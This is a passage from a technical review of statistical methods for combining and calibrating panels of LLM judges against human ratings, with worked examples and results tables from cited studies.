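| Method | SummEval, 50 | SummEval, 1,600 | Topical-Chat, 50 | Topical-Chat, 360 | WMT22, 50 | WMT22, 19,725 |
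|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.536 | 0.558 | 0.718 | 0.705 | 0.439 | 0.438 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

AGORA did best in every column, but it beat the mean by only 0.005 to 0.027. On SummEval, the trimmed mean achieved about 60% of that gain. Another simple rule, dropping the judge that agrees least with the others, came within 0.019 of AGORA everywhere and slightly beat it on the small WMT22 samples.

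Each part of the model raised the correlation slightly on the small SummEval samples. The thresholds alone raised it from 0.518 to 0.527, the reliabilities raised it to 0.540, and the links between dimensions raised it to 0.545.

The number of texts needed to estimate useful weights depends on how much the judges differ in accuracy. Ahn simulated five judges whose ratings correlated with true quality at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The combined score correlated with quality at 0.89 under the best possible weights, compared with 0.86 for the mean. Weights estimated from 25 texts beat the mean in only 47% of trials, but weights estimated from 100 texts beat it in 96%. If the judges differed half as much, they would have to rate about four times as many texts. An evaluator with 25 long reports and three similarly accurate judges therefore has little reason to use estimated weights instead of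 the mean.

AGORA keeps the assumption of conditional independence, and Ahn acknowledges that the result inherits any bias that all the judges share.

### Ising models: judges that depend on each other

Some methods drop that assumption. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for each pair of judges. Let x(j) be 1 if judge j answers yes and 0 if it answers no. For a report whose true answer is y, the probability of a set of answers is proportional to

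exp( Σ h(j,y) x(j) + Σ W(j,k,y) x(j) x(k) ).

The first sum runs over the judges and the second over the pairs of judges. The number h(j,y) describes judge j's own tendency to say yes. If W(j,k,y) is positive, judges j and k say yes together more often than their individual tendencies alone would produce. If every W is zero, the model becomes Dawid–Skene.

If the judges' answers depend on each other in the same way whether the true answer is yes or no, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for this dependence. If the dependence differs, the best rule must also use information about which pairs of judges both answered yes, so agreement can be evidence. For example, suppose every judge answers yes half the time whatever the true answer is, but the judges agree much more often when it is yes. A large panel can then identify nearly every true answer from how closely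 the judges agree, even though no single judge's answer is informative.

Balasubramanian and colleagues construct an example with three judges, where the first and third are similar and the second is different. The first judge answers no and the other two answer yes. Given the links between the judges, the probability that the true answer is yes is 3.8%. An evaluator who assumes the judges are independent would calculate 96.8%, even with the correct error rates for each judge.

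However, this combination of answers occurs for only about one item in 400. Across all eight possible combinations, assuming independence lowers accuracy from about 86% to 84%. The example is also unusual because the first and third judges say yes to more than 90% of the items whose true answer is no.

The gains on real data were larger. Six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, answered yes/no questions about short passages, online comments and news summaries:

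| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, independence assumed | Same links for both answers | Different links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is the comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is the summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

The researchers estimated these models from 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items per task. With six judges, the full model has 42 judge parameters, compared with 12 for Dawid–Skene. With nine judges, the full model has 90. A typical collection of long reports is far too small to estimate so many parameters.

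### CARE: quality and shared influences

An Ising model describes which judges agree but doesn't explain why. Zhao and colleagues assume that judges' scores depend on one hidden quality factor and on other hidden factors, called confounders, such as a preference for long texts. Their method, CARE, tries to separate these factors and then estimates only quality.

For numerical scores, CARE starts with the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. The inverse shows which judges remain related after controlling for all the others' scores. CARE splits it into a sparse part, which represents direct links between particular judges, and a second part, which represents the few hidden factors that influence many judges at once.

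The calculation finds the factors but doesn't label them. CARE assumes that quality causes more shared variation than any confounder, so it takes the strongest factor to be quality. An evaluator who has a few human ratings can use them to check this. Without human ratings, the evaluator can instead choose the factor that influences all the judges most evenly.

CARE's assumption that the strongest factor in the ratings is quality is reasonable when texts differ greatly in quality and little in length, but riskier when lengths vary widely, as they do among the surveys in SurGE. If length strongly affects the judges' ratings, it could be the strongest factor, and CARE would then keep the length bias and remove the quality signal.

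Zhao and colleagues also examined the remaining factors for Review-5K, a collection of machine learning papers with ratings from conference reviewers. One factor had a correlation of 0.49 with text length, and another −0.46. This fits the idea that judges react to length in different ways, although the researchers don't claim length is the only possible explanation.

For yes/no answers and preferences, a second version called CARE-Tensor divides the judges into three groups that are nearly independent of each other and recovers the factors from the joint pattern of all three. On the six collections of comments and answer pairs, its average accuracy was 72%, compared with 67% for the mean and 64% for a majority vote. The version for numerical scores reached 66%, no better than the mean.

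CARE-Tensor also accepted none of the wrong responses that relied on "Thought process:", but it still accepted 37% of those that relied on "Solution".

### Why ratings alone cannot identify quality

Suppose three judges score reports only by quality and three others only by length, and that quality and length are unrelated and vary equally. The scores fall into two groups of three, but they don't show which group measures quality, because the table of scores would look the same if the groups switched roles. Scoring more reports wouldn't help. Adding a fourth judge that scores by length would make length the strongest shared factor.

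Shin and Sala prove a general version of this. If two unrelated factors of equal strength influence the scores, they can be swapped or mixed without changing the distribution of the scores. An evaluator therefore needs other information or an assumption to decide which factor is quality.

VoirDire gets this information by editing the texts. Each edit should change something like the formatting without changing the quality. The same judges then score both versions, and any consistent difference between the two scores is a bias.

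For each edited text, let Δ be the list of changes in the judges' scores. VoirDire averages the products of these changes into a matrix G, which shows how strongly each judge reacts to the edits and which judges react together. It uses G twice:

1. It reduces the part of the original scores that follows the directions in which the edits moved them.
2. It chooses weights w that make the combined score vary as much as possible between texts, relative to a penalty for sensitivity to the edits.

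Suppose extra headings raise the scores of A and B by 1 point each and leave C's score unchanged. The panel score rises by 0.67 with equal weights, but by only 0.33 with weights of 1/6 each for A and B and 2/3 for C. The penalty is based on the square of this change, so it falls from 0.44 to 0.11.

When formatting was added to the texts, the panel score changed by an average of 0.51 with the plain mean and 0.30 with VoirDire. When references were added, the average changes were 0.33 and 0.23. Zhao and colleagues had reported 0.38 and 0.23 for CARE on the same kinds of rewrites, so editing had a clear advantage over CARE only for formatting. A small change isn't enough to show that a method works, because a panel that gave every text the same score would have a change of zero.

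One kind of edit can also reveal a more general bias. When Shin and Sala used other formatting changes, such as numbered sections, they kept 72% to 81% of the improvement on the original formatting test and more than 90% of the improvement on the test with references. The judges whose ratings changed most after the edits also tended to agree less with the human ratings, so an evaluator could use a few edits to spot weak judges.

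VoirDire still gives more weight to judges whose ratings vary more between texts, whatever the cause, so a bias that no edit targets can remain. Formatting is easy to change without affecting quality, but surface coverage is much harder, because adding or removing a section on a neighbouring topic usually makes a report better or worse. To test whether a judge favours reports from its own model family, the evaluator could have a model from another developer reword the report, but would have to check that the content stayed the same.

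Editing also takes a lot of computation for long texts. The experiments used 32 edited texts for each kind of edit, and usually three to five kinds. With four kinds and three judges, this adds 384 ratings, or about 3.5 million input tokens if each report has 9,000 tokens.

VoirDire also uses some human ratings. Shin and Sala set aside 10% or 15% of each dataset as a validation set with known answers. They used it to choose a few kinds of edits from between 12 and 53 candidates, and to set the strength of the correction. They also tuned CARE on validation data, as Zhao and colleagues had done, whereas a plain mean needs no such data.

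### Two claims of 26.8%

The abstracts of both papers mention improvements of up to 26.8%, but they refer to different comparisons. Both figures are reductions in mean absolute error, the average distance between the panel score and the reference score:

| | CARE | VoirDire |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | UltraFeedback, rated chatbot answers | Yelp, customer reviews with star ratings |
| Compared with | Majority vote | CARE |
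| Reduction in error | From 0.851 to 0.623 | From 0.694 to 0.508 |
| Error of the plain mean | 0.686 | 1.089 |
| Reduction compared with the plain mean | 9% | 53% |

The Yelp task also differs from judging a report because the judges read a review and estimate how many stars the customer gave, rather than rating the quality of the writing.

The VoirDire comparison may also have a problem. Shin and Sala state that all methods used the same judges and texts, but CARE's error on Yelp and its standard deviation are identical in the two papers, while the errors of the plain mean differ (1.037 and 1.089). Shin and Sala may therefore have copied CARE's result from the earlier paper, in which case the two methods worked from different scores.

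Averages over several datasets are more informative than the best result. On the six datasets with numerical scores in CARE, its error was on average 15% lower than the plain mean's and 18% lower than a majority vote's. (The paper's text gives 17% and 13%, which don't match its table.) VoirDire's error was on average 7.4% lower than that of the best other method on each dataset.

These gains don't necessarily mean better rankings, because the error also falls when a method only moves the scores closer to the human scale. Ahn ran CARE without labelled data and measured rank correlation. CARE was no better than the mean on samples of 50 texts, and beat it by 0.003 to 0.016 on the full benchmarks.

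Review-5K is the only dataset of long texts in these comparisons. The judges rated whole papers on a scale from 1 to 10. The plain mean of their ratings had an error of 2.27, compared with 1.96 for CARE and 1.86 for VoirDire. An error of nearly two points is still large. Averages of several reviewers' ratings tend to lie near the middle of the scale, so guessing the same middling score for every paper might do as well.

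### What weights can and cannot remove

Weights can cancel a shared bias only if the judges have it to different degrees. Let L be how far a report's length is above or below average, and let c(j) be how strongly judge j rewards length. If the judge's score is t + c(j)L + e(j), with t the correct score and e(j) independent noise, then weights that add up to 1 give

t + L Σ w(j)c(j) + Σ w(j)e(j).

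If every judge has the same c, the middle term is cL whatever the weights are. If c is instead 1 for A and B and 0.5 for C, weights of −0.5, −0.5 and 2 remove the bias. But the noise variance is then 0.25 + 0.25 + 4 = 4.5 times that of a single judge. With the plain mean it is one third that of a single judge, so removing the bias this way makes the noise variance 13.5 times as large.

This helps explain why Kohli found that stable reweighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the nine judges' accuracy and that of independent judges, a gain of 0.8 percentage points. AGORA's gains over the mean are also small.

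The Ising models are harder to reconcile with this result. They beat a majority vote by 8 to 10 points, and three of their six judges were also in the nine-judge panel. Ties among six judges may explain some of the difference, but the models also beat a weighted vote, which rarely ties, by 7 or 8 points. Kohli argues that methods that model confounders face the same limit, but tested only Dawid–Skene and two kinds of weights based on human labels. Running the Ising models on the nine judges' answers would test whether the links between judges contain information that ordinary weights miss.

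CARE and VoirDire had more room for improvement because their judges were weak, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They also used 11 to 20 judges, many more than most evaluators could afford for long reports.

A panel of three judges gives these methods very little information. Three judges can answer a yes/no question in eight combinations, and the frequencies of those combinations give seven independent numbers. Dawid–Skene has seven unknowns, two for each judge and one for the share of cases where the true answer is yes, so no data is left to estimate links between the judges or test whether they are independent. Information about shared bias therefore has to come from outside the original ratings, either from edited texts or from people.

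## Calibrating panel scores to human ratings

Human ratings offer the most direct way to correct a bias that all the judges share. Suppose a panel and a group of people score the same three reports:

| Report | Panel | People |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The panel ranks the reports in the same order as the human ratings, so Spearman's correlation is 1. But an evaluator who publishes every report that scores at least 0.7 would publish all three using the panel's scores and only X using the human ratings.

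This panel is too lenient, with an average score of 0.8 compared with 0.6 from people. Its scores are also too close together, spanning 0.2 points while the human scores span 0.4. The formula 2 × panel score − 1 corrects both problems. Subtracting 0.2 from every score would correct only the leniency, and would leave X at 0.7 instead of 0.8.

With real reports, the human scores scatter around the calibration line. A calibrated score of 0.6 means that human raters give reports with that panel score 0.6 on average, though they may give a particular report 0.4 or 0.8. An evaluator therefore also needs to know how far to trust a single calibrated score.

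### Severity and stretch

A judge's scale can be uneven as well as too narrow. In the 2024 test ELITR-Bench, GPT-4 rated answers from 1 to 10. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) reports that these ratings fell into only three groups that matched distinct levels of human score (1–2, 3–5 and 6–10). A 9 from GPT-4 therefore meant little more than a 6, and a linear adjustment can't correct this unevenness.

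Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, use a regression to separate the reasons why graders give different scores. Each rating depends on a hidden value

φ = overall level + grader's severity + quality of the system that wrote the text + difficulty of the task,

and a series of cutpoints turns φ into a score, as the thresholds do in AGORA.

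The evaluator can add a term for each pair of grader and writing system to show whether a judge favours its own model family. Another version treats people and language models as two groups of graders. It estimates each group's average severity and uses that average to stabilise the severity estimates for graders with few ratings.

In one example from Dubois and colleagues, Krippendorff's alpha between the graders was below zero because people gave higher scores than the language models did. The graders hardly differed in how they scored particular tasks, and removing each grader's severity made alpha much higher. All the data in the paper are simulated, so the example shows that the method can detect such an effect, but not how severe real judges are. The graders also share one set of cutpoints, so these models describe severity better than they describe how widely each grader spreads scores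 across the scale.

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 rate the fluency of short news summaries. Its ratings had an alpha of −0.42 with those of experts. The prompt asked for text without formatting problems, but all the summaries were in lower case, which may have lowered every score. A small model that predicted the expert ratings from Gemma's internal activations reached an alpha of 0.56. Part of this gain probably comes from calibration, because the small model learned the experts' scale from 1,280 rated summaries and Gemma did not.

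### LLM-Rubric: predicting each human rater

Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Rubric*, calibrate a judge to individual people. Their texts are conversations in which a user asks an AI assistant for help with Microsoft's Azure software, and the aim is to predict how each rater scores the user's overall satisfaction from 1 to 4. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 answers nine questions about the conversation in separate calls. Eight concern aspects such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, and one concerns overall satisfaction. The software records the probability of every possible answer.
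2. A small neural network takes all these probabilities as its input x. Its first layer calculates z = σ((W + W(a))x), where all raters share the weights W, and W(a) is an adjustment for rater a. The second layer has the same form.
3. For each question, the network outputs a probability for each answer that rater a might give. The mean of this distribution is the predicted rating.

The network can use the answer about citations to correct its prediction of overall satisfaction, and predict lower ratings for a strict rater. Hashemi and colleagues trained it first on all nine questions and then only on overall satisfaction.

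The training data were 741 sets of ratings by 24 annotators, covering 250 conversations with simulated users. For the final test, 13 of the annotators held and rated 223 conversations themselves. The errors are root-mean-square errors:

| Method | Error, simulated users | Error, real users | Correlation, real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's expected score for satisfaction | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
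| Average rating for every conversation | 0.82 | 0.82 | – |
| Calibration with the satisfaction question only | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| All nine questions | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The uncalibrated judge did worse than a method that always predicts the average. With all nine questions, the error was less than half the uncalibrated judge's.

However, the reported errors and correlations are inconsistent. On the simulated conversations, the predictions had a correlation of 0.40 with ratings whose standard deviation was about 0.82. The error must therefore be at least 0.82 × √(1 − 0.40²), or about 0.75, but the reported error is 0.40. Both figures can be right only if the researchers calculated them over different groupings of the ratings, such as separately for each rater. Until someone resolves this, the correlation of 0.35 is the safer guide to how well the method ranks conversations.

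Removing the rater-specific weights raised the error on the real conversations from 0.42 to 0.60, a larger increase than removing any single question caused. To get one score for a report, an evaluator can average the predictions for all the raters. The network could also take several judges' answers as input, but using three judges would triple the inputs to about 108, which makes overfitting likely with a few hundred ratings.

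### Learned combinations for longer texts and larger panels

Jain (2025), in *Human-Aligned Long-Form Evaluation (HALF-Eval)*, tried a simpler method on articles and blog posts of 1,000 to 2,000 words. Annotators scored each text on a short checklist and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. A regression learned how the checklist scores predict the overall score. Amazon's Nova Pro then filled in the checklist for new texts, and the regression combined its scores. For a collection of essays, Jain used a mixture of the article model (70%) and the blog model (30%). The average distance from the human score was:

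| Text | Average of Nova Pro's scores | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 1.28 | 1.43 |
| Blog posts | 2.01 | 2.04 |
| Essays | 4.29 | 3.14 |

Jain writes that the regression also improved the scores for blog posts, but these figures show an improvement only for essays, where the error is still more than three points.

The result may be due to the design. The regression learned from people's checklist scores, so it could learn how people weigh the criteria but not how lenient Nova Pro is. It would be better to fit the regression to the judges' own answers. The human ratings were also poor. Cohen's kappa was 0.30 for articles and 0.16 for blog posts, and Jain replaced missing ratings with 1, the lowest possible score.

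On articles, the regression's scores had a similar spread to the human scores, whereas Nova Pro's were bunched near the top. This similarity did not make the regression's scores more accurate. A method can reproduce the human distribution exactly and still give high scores to the wrong texts.

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, combined ten judges, each with a rubric for one quality such as truthfulness or clarity. They used 2,000 chatbot answers and measured R², the share of the variation in the target scores that a method explains:

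| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Mean of the ten judges | 0.498 |
| Mean, rescaled by linear regression | 0.544 |
| Sum of one fitted curve per judge | 0.575 |
| Small neural network | 0.578 |

Rescaling alone, which needs only two fitted numbers, accounted for more than half of the neural network's gain over the mean. The sum of curves did almost as well as the network, and an evaluator can plot each curve to see how a judge's score affects the result.

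Llama 3.1 405B, rather than people, produced the target scores. It played 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, with one chosen at random for each answer. When the target was the average of all 14 characters' scores, R² for the sum of curves rose to 0.695. Much of the variation the first models left unexplained therefore came from differences between characters, which no combination of judges could have predicted.

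### Bridge: explaining the gap between judges and people

A regression can also include features of the text that affect judges and people differently. In *Bridge*, the method of Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, each text has a hidden human score Z, and the judge's hidden score is

βZ + γ₁X₁ + γ₂X₂ + …

Each X is a measurable feature, such as length or the amount of bold type, and its γ shows how much more (or less) that feature counts in the judge's ratings than in people's. β describes the judge's stretch, and separate cutoffs for people and the judge account for severity.

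The evaluator cannot observe Z, but can calculate the judge's hidden score from the probabilities the judge gives to each rating. For a yes/no question, this score is the log-odds of "yes". The evaluator then fits an ordinal regression that predicts the human ratings from this score and the features.

Suppose β is 1, γ is −0.4 per standard deviation of length, and the judge is as severe as people are. If people would say yes to a text of average length with probability 0.6, the judge would too. For a text one standard deviation longer that people like equally well, the judge's probability of saying yes drops to 0.5.

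Maia Polo and colleagues tested six judges on 2,780 rated answers from BigGen Bench and 5,000 comparisons of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena. With 20 to 320 human labels, the method predicted human ratings better than the judges' raw probabilities did. Most of the improvement came from correcting severity and stretch, without using any features.

All six judges rated long answers lower than people did, relative to their other ratings. The judges may still reward length, but less than people do. If so, removing the effect of length from their scores would move those scores further from human ratings. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports this problem on SummEval, where people also tend to prefer longer summaries, and correcting for length made it harder to find the best ones. The correction helped on LLMBar, where length was unrelated to the known preferences.

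Long reports may behave differently from chatbot answers, as Qwen3-Max's high score for the padded chemistry answer suggests, so an evaluator should estimate γ on reports rather than reuse a value from tests with chatbot answers. The estimates are also only associations. If long answers tend to contain more examples, the coefficient for length may reflect the examples.

### Correcting a yes rate

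Sometimes the evaluator needs only the share of reports that meet a criterion. A sample with human answers can then be used to estimate the panel's sensitivity (how often it answers "yes" when people do) and specificity (how often it answers "no" when people do) for that criterion. Dawid–Skene has to estimate these rates without human answers.

The panel says yes to some reports correctly and to others by mistake, so

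observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose a panel says that 800 of 1,000 reports state their limitations, with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.44. The corrected rate is

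(0.80 + 0.44 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.44 − 1) = 0.24/0.40 = 0.6.

The formula corrects the total but doesn't identify which reports the panel misjudged. The panel's verdict is right for 576 of the 800 reports that got a "yes" (72%) and 176 of the 200 that got a "no" (88%).

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If the specificity of 0.44 comes from 50 reports, its standard error is 0.07. Moving the specificity down or up by one standard error changes the corrected rate from 0.60 to 0.52 or 0.66. The corrected rate can even be impossible. This panel gives a "yes" to 56% of the reports that deserve a "no", so if it gave a "yes" to only 50% of a new batch, the corrected rate would be −0.15. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes the same problem in estimates of how common a disease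 is.

False positives matter most when "yes" is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. On 164 pairs of points with known labels, the model's sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. At these rates, if the model labeled 5% of pairs as similar, the true share would be only about 2%.

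The researchers calculated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole papers and drawing new values for the two error rates. Resampling whole papers accounts for the relation between pairs from the same paper. A panel's answers to many questions about one report are related in the same way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for a confidence interval and a way to choose the human-labelled texts so that the interval is narrower.

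### Correcting an average with a few human ratings

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average directly and also works for graded scores. Suppose the panel rates 1,000 reports and people rate a random 100 of them. The panel's average is 0.80 for all the reports and 0.78 for the sample, and the human average for the sample is 0.58. The estimate is

human average of the sample + λ × (panel's average for all reports − panel's average for the sample).

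With λ = 1, this is 0.58 + (0.80 − 0.78) = 0.60. The panel scored the sample slightly lower than the full set, so the estimate adds 0.02 to correct for the weaker sample. The panel's leniency cancels out because it raises both panel averages.

A noisy panel can make the estimate worse than the human average alone if λ is always 1. As *Noisy but Valid* (2026) explains, a refinement called PPI++ therefore picks the λ that minimises the variance. If the panel has rated many more reports than people have, the variance is then approximately

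(1 − ρ²) × variance of the human ratings / number of human ratings,

where ρ is the correlation between panel and human scores. With ρ = 0.5, 100 human ratings are as informative as 133 would be without the panel. With ρ = 0.7 they are worth 196, and with ρ = 0.9 they are worth 526.

High correlations are hardest to get when the texts come from the strongest models. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can save more than half of the human labels. For example, suppose a model and a judge each answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly, with independent errors, and the judge marks the model's answers as right when they match its own. The correlation between the judge's marks and the truth is 0.62, so 100 human labels combined with the judge's marks are worth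 as much as 164 human labels alone. In their tests, the savings were smaller than the theoretical limit.

The limit also applies to a panel whose combined verdict is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. The limit concerns answers that are right or wrong, so it doesn't carry over exactly to coherence scores. But a panel of cheap judges rating reports by a much stronger model is in a similar position, so the evaluator should not plan on using the panel to replace most of the human ratings.

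### When the judges disagree

None of these corrections shows which individual ratings are wrong. Disagreement within the panel is the obvious warning sign, and Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tested how well it works. Panels of five to 17 judges chose between two options, mostly for short texts. The researchers then kept only the half of the verdicts that looked safest, and counted the errors that remained:

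| Benchmark | Errors in all verdicts | Half with the clearest votes | Half with the lowest SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 25.2% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval (made-up content) | 19.4% | 12.9% | 7.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 23.0% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 37.1% | 31.1% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² (chatbot answers) | 21.0% | 19.7% | 16.0% |

A split vote is a weak sign of an error. In a random pair of one wrong and one right verdict, the wrong one has the more divided vote 52% to 74% of the time, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%. On Chatbot Arena, a quarter of the verdicts with the clearest votes were wrong.

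SCUR, the researchers' own measure, combines three warning signs and needs no known answers:

- The panel's overall preference is close to 50–50.
- A judge is uncertain, or its confidence doesn't match what the other judges' answers predict.
- The preference changes when the researchers swap the two options or reword the rubric.

Sensitivity to changes in the setup can expose errors that all the judges share. On one Chatbot Arena item, every judge chose the same wrong answer, but their preferences were among the most sensitive to such changes, so SCUR gave the item a risk score of 0.97 out of 1. Ba and colleagues also found that when at least 80% of the judges agreed, SCUR separated right from wrong verdicts better than the simpler measures did.

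Such tests use many input tokens when the texts are long. On two of the benchmarks, each judge rated every item under six conditions. At that rate, three judges would read a 9,000-token report 18 times in total, using 162,000 input tokens. When a judge rates one report at a time, there are no options to swap, but an evaluator could reword or reorder the questions.

SCUR ranks verdicts by risk but doesn't give the probability that one is wrong. The evaluator again needs human answers to estimate it. A simple approach is to measure how often people agree with the panel on 3–0 votes and on 2–1 votes, then use those rates as estimates for new verdicts with the same split. In Kohli's data, unanimous verdicts were right much more often than split ones.

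### When a calibration stops working

A calibration holds only for texts like those used to fit it. Hashemi and colleagues moved from simulated to real conversations on the same topic, but did not test other kinds of text. A panel's error rates can also vary with the kind of text. For example, a panel may spot missing limitations easily in medical reports but poorly in market research, so a correction based on the medical reports would give a wrong rate for the market research. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version of the correction that lets error rates differ between groups of texts.

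The yes-rate correction can reuse old error rates for a new writing system's reports only if the panel makes errors at the same rates on those reports, which it may not. Prediction-powered inference avoids this requirement by using human ratings of the new system's reports, but people must then rate reports from each new system.

The number of human ratings limits how well the evaluator can correct panel scores. Suppose human scores scatter around the calibration line with a standard deviation of 0.15, and panel scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 25 rated reports, the standard error is 0.03 for the average level but 0.3 for the slope. The evaluator can therefore correct the panel's overall severity fairly well, but can only roughly correct how much it stretches or compresses the differences between reports. Adding some very good and very bad reports to the sample makes the slope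 estimate more precise.

When human labels are scarce, it helps to learn what you can from the judges' own ratings first. Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, use the ratings of many automatic judges to describe each task and each writing system with a few numbers. They need human labels only to estimate how human ratings relate to those numbers, and as little as 10% of the labels was enough to recover rankings within categories of tasks. More labels don't help if the raters are consistently too strict or too lenient, because calibration fits the panel's scores to their standard.

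A calibration can become inaccurate when a developer updates a judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) notes that scores for individual answers are likely to vary more than pairwise comparisons when the judge model changes. In the test by Rao and Callison-Burch, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the more lenient Gemini 3 Flash would have raised the average score without any change in the reports. An evaluator can detect this kind of shift by keeping the human-rated reports and having the updated panel score them again. If those reports and the human standard are still representative, the old human ratings are enough to fit a new calibration.

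## Checking a panel against human judgements

The corrections in the previous section fit a panel's scores to human ratings and take those ratings as the standard. A validation study measures how well the panel's scores match human ratings on texts that were not used to build the panel. It also has to establish how good the human ratings are.

### A validation study step by step

To validate the three judges and five coherence questions from the worked example, an evaluator first chooses the reports. A random sample is best for estimating average performance, but it may contain few reports of an unusual kind. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied one-sentence interpretations of interview excerpts. They picked 60 that covered short and long excerpts, complete and broken sentences, interviewers and interviewees, and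 all five models that had written the interpretations. A sample of reports should likewise cover the topics, lengths and report-writing systems for which the evaluator will use the panel.

Next, the evaluator recruits raters, who answer the same five questions without seeing each other's answers or the judges'. Three raters per report is a reasonable minimum, but the same three people need not rate every report. Han and colleagues divided the work among four people so that each rated 45 of the 60 interpretations. Hwang and colleagues paid experts $31 an hour, and each report took them about 16 minutes. At that pace and pay, three ratings for each of 100 reports would take about 80 hours and cost about $2,500.

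Before looking at the panel's scores, the evaluator measures how well the human raters agree. Han and colleagues found an intraclass correlation of only 0.49 to 0.55 for a single rater but 0.74 to 0.78 for the average of three, so they used the averages. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated language models' responses, and the intraclass correlation for their average was 0.996. Noise in ratings that reliable does not explain a judge's disagreement with them.

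The evaluator then divides the reports into a development set, for choosing questions, judges and weights, and a test set, for the final comparison. Reports on the same topic belong in the same set, since a question tuned on one of them may suit the others unusually well. Han and Kim (2026) divided their texts this way in *Agreement Without Alignment*, with 20% for development. They extracted the human ratings of the test texts only after fixing the rubrics, judges and settings.

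It is worth trying the judges on a few easy cases before the full run. Han and Kim wrote 30 items, half of them clearly good and half clearly bad. One criterion was that a response should not ask the user follow-up questions, but two judges passed a response made up entirely of them. One of these judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that the response failed and then returned "true", which meant a pass.

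Finally, every judge rates the test reports, and the evaluator compares the panel score, and each judge's own score, with the human reference.

### What each measure can miss

A correlation doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low. In Han and colleagues' study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the five models somewhat as people did (Spearman's correlation of 0.60), but its average score was too high for every model, by 0.91 points on a five-point scale. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) lists correlations between judges and experts from 13 studies, which range from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69. These correlations don't show whether a judge would pass the right share of texts.

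Raw agreement falls when a judge rates consistently higher or lower than humans do, but a judge can raise it by giving the most common answer. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human verdict 84.9% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. These figures imply a chance agreement of 69%. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to evenly balanced labels, but balanced labels lower chance agreement, which would narrow the gap.

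Kappa has the opposite weakness, because it can be low when one answer is rare even if the judge handles both answers well. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) therefore recommends the measure in its title, which Lu and colleagues used for their automated reviewer. Suppose a panel is right about 90% of the reports that deserve a "yes" and 90% of those that deserve a "no". If half the reports deserve a "yes", kappa is 0.8, and if only 5% do, it is 0.43. Balanced accuracy is 0.9 in both cases, so it doesn't show that about two thirds of the panel's yes answers are wrong when only 5% of the reports deserve a "yes".

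Results can look much better for whole writing systems than for single texts, because averaging over many texts removes most of the noise. Suppose the average quality of reports differs between systems with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the quality of reports by the same system varies with a standard deviation of 1. A judge scores each report as its system's average quality plus random noise, also with a standard deviation of 1, so it can't detect quality differences between reports by the same system. Its scores correlate with quality at 0.08 for single reports and 0.9 for averages of 100 reports per system. This judge could rank the systems, but its score for a single report would be nearly useless.

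In the interview study, the judge's coherence score correlated more strongly with people's overall ratings of the five models than its other separate scores did (0.67, which could easily be chance with only five models). But the judge had given full marks for coherence to 59 of the 60 interpretations that people rated.

### The ceiling set by noisy human ratings

Even a perfect panel cannot correlate perfectly with a noisy human reference. If the errors in the two sets of scores are independent, then

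observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the panel × reliability of the human reference),

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that does not come from random error. Psychologists call the reduction attenuation. The evaluator will use the panel's scores with their noise, so it makes sense to correct only for the noise in the human reference:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √R(k).

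Here R(k) is the reliability of the average of k raters. The Spearman–Brown formula calculates it from the reliability of a single rater:

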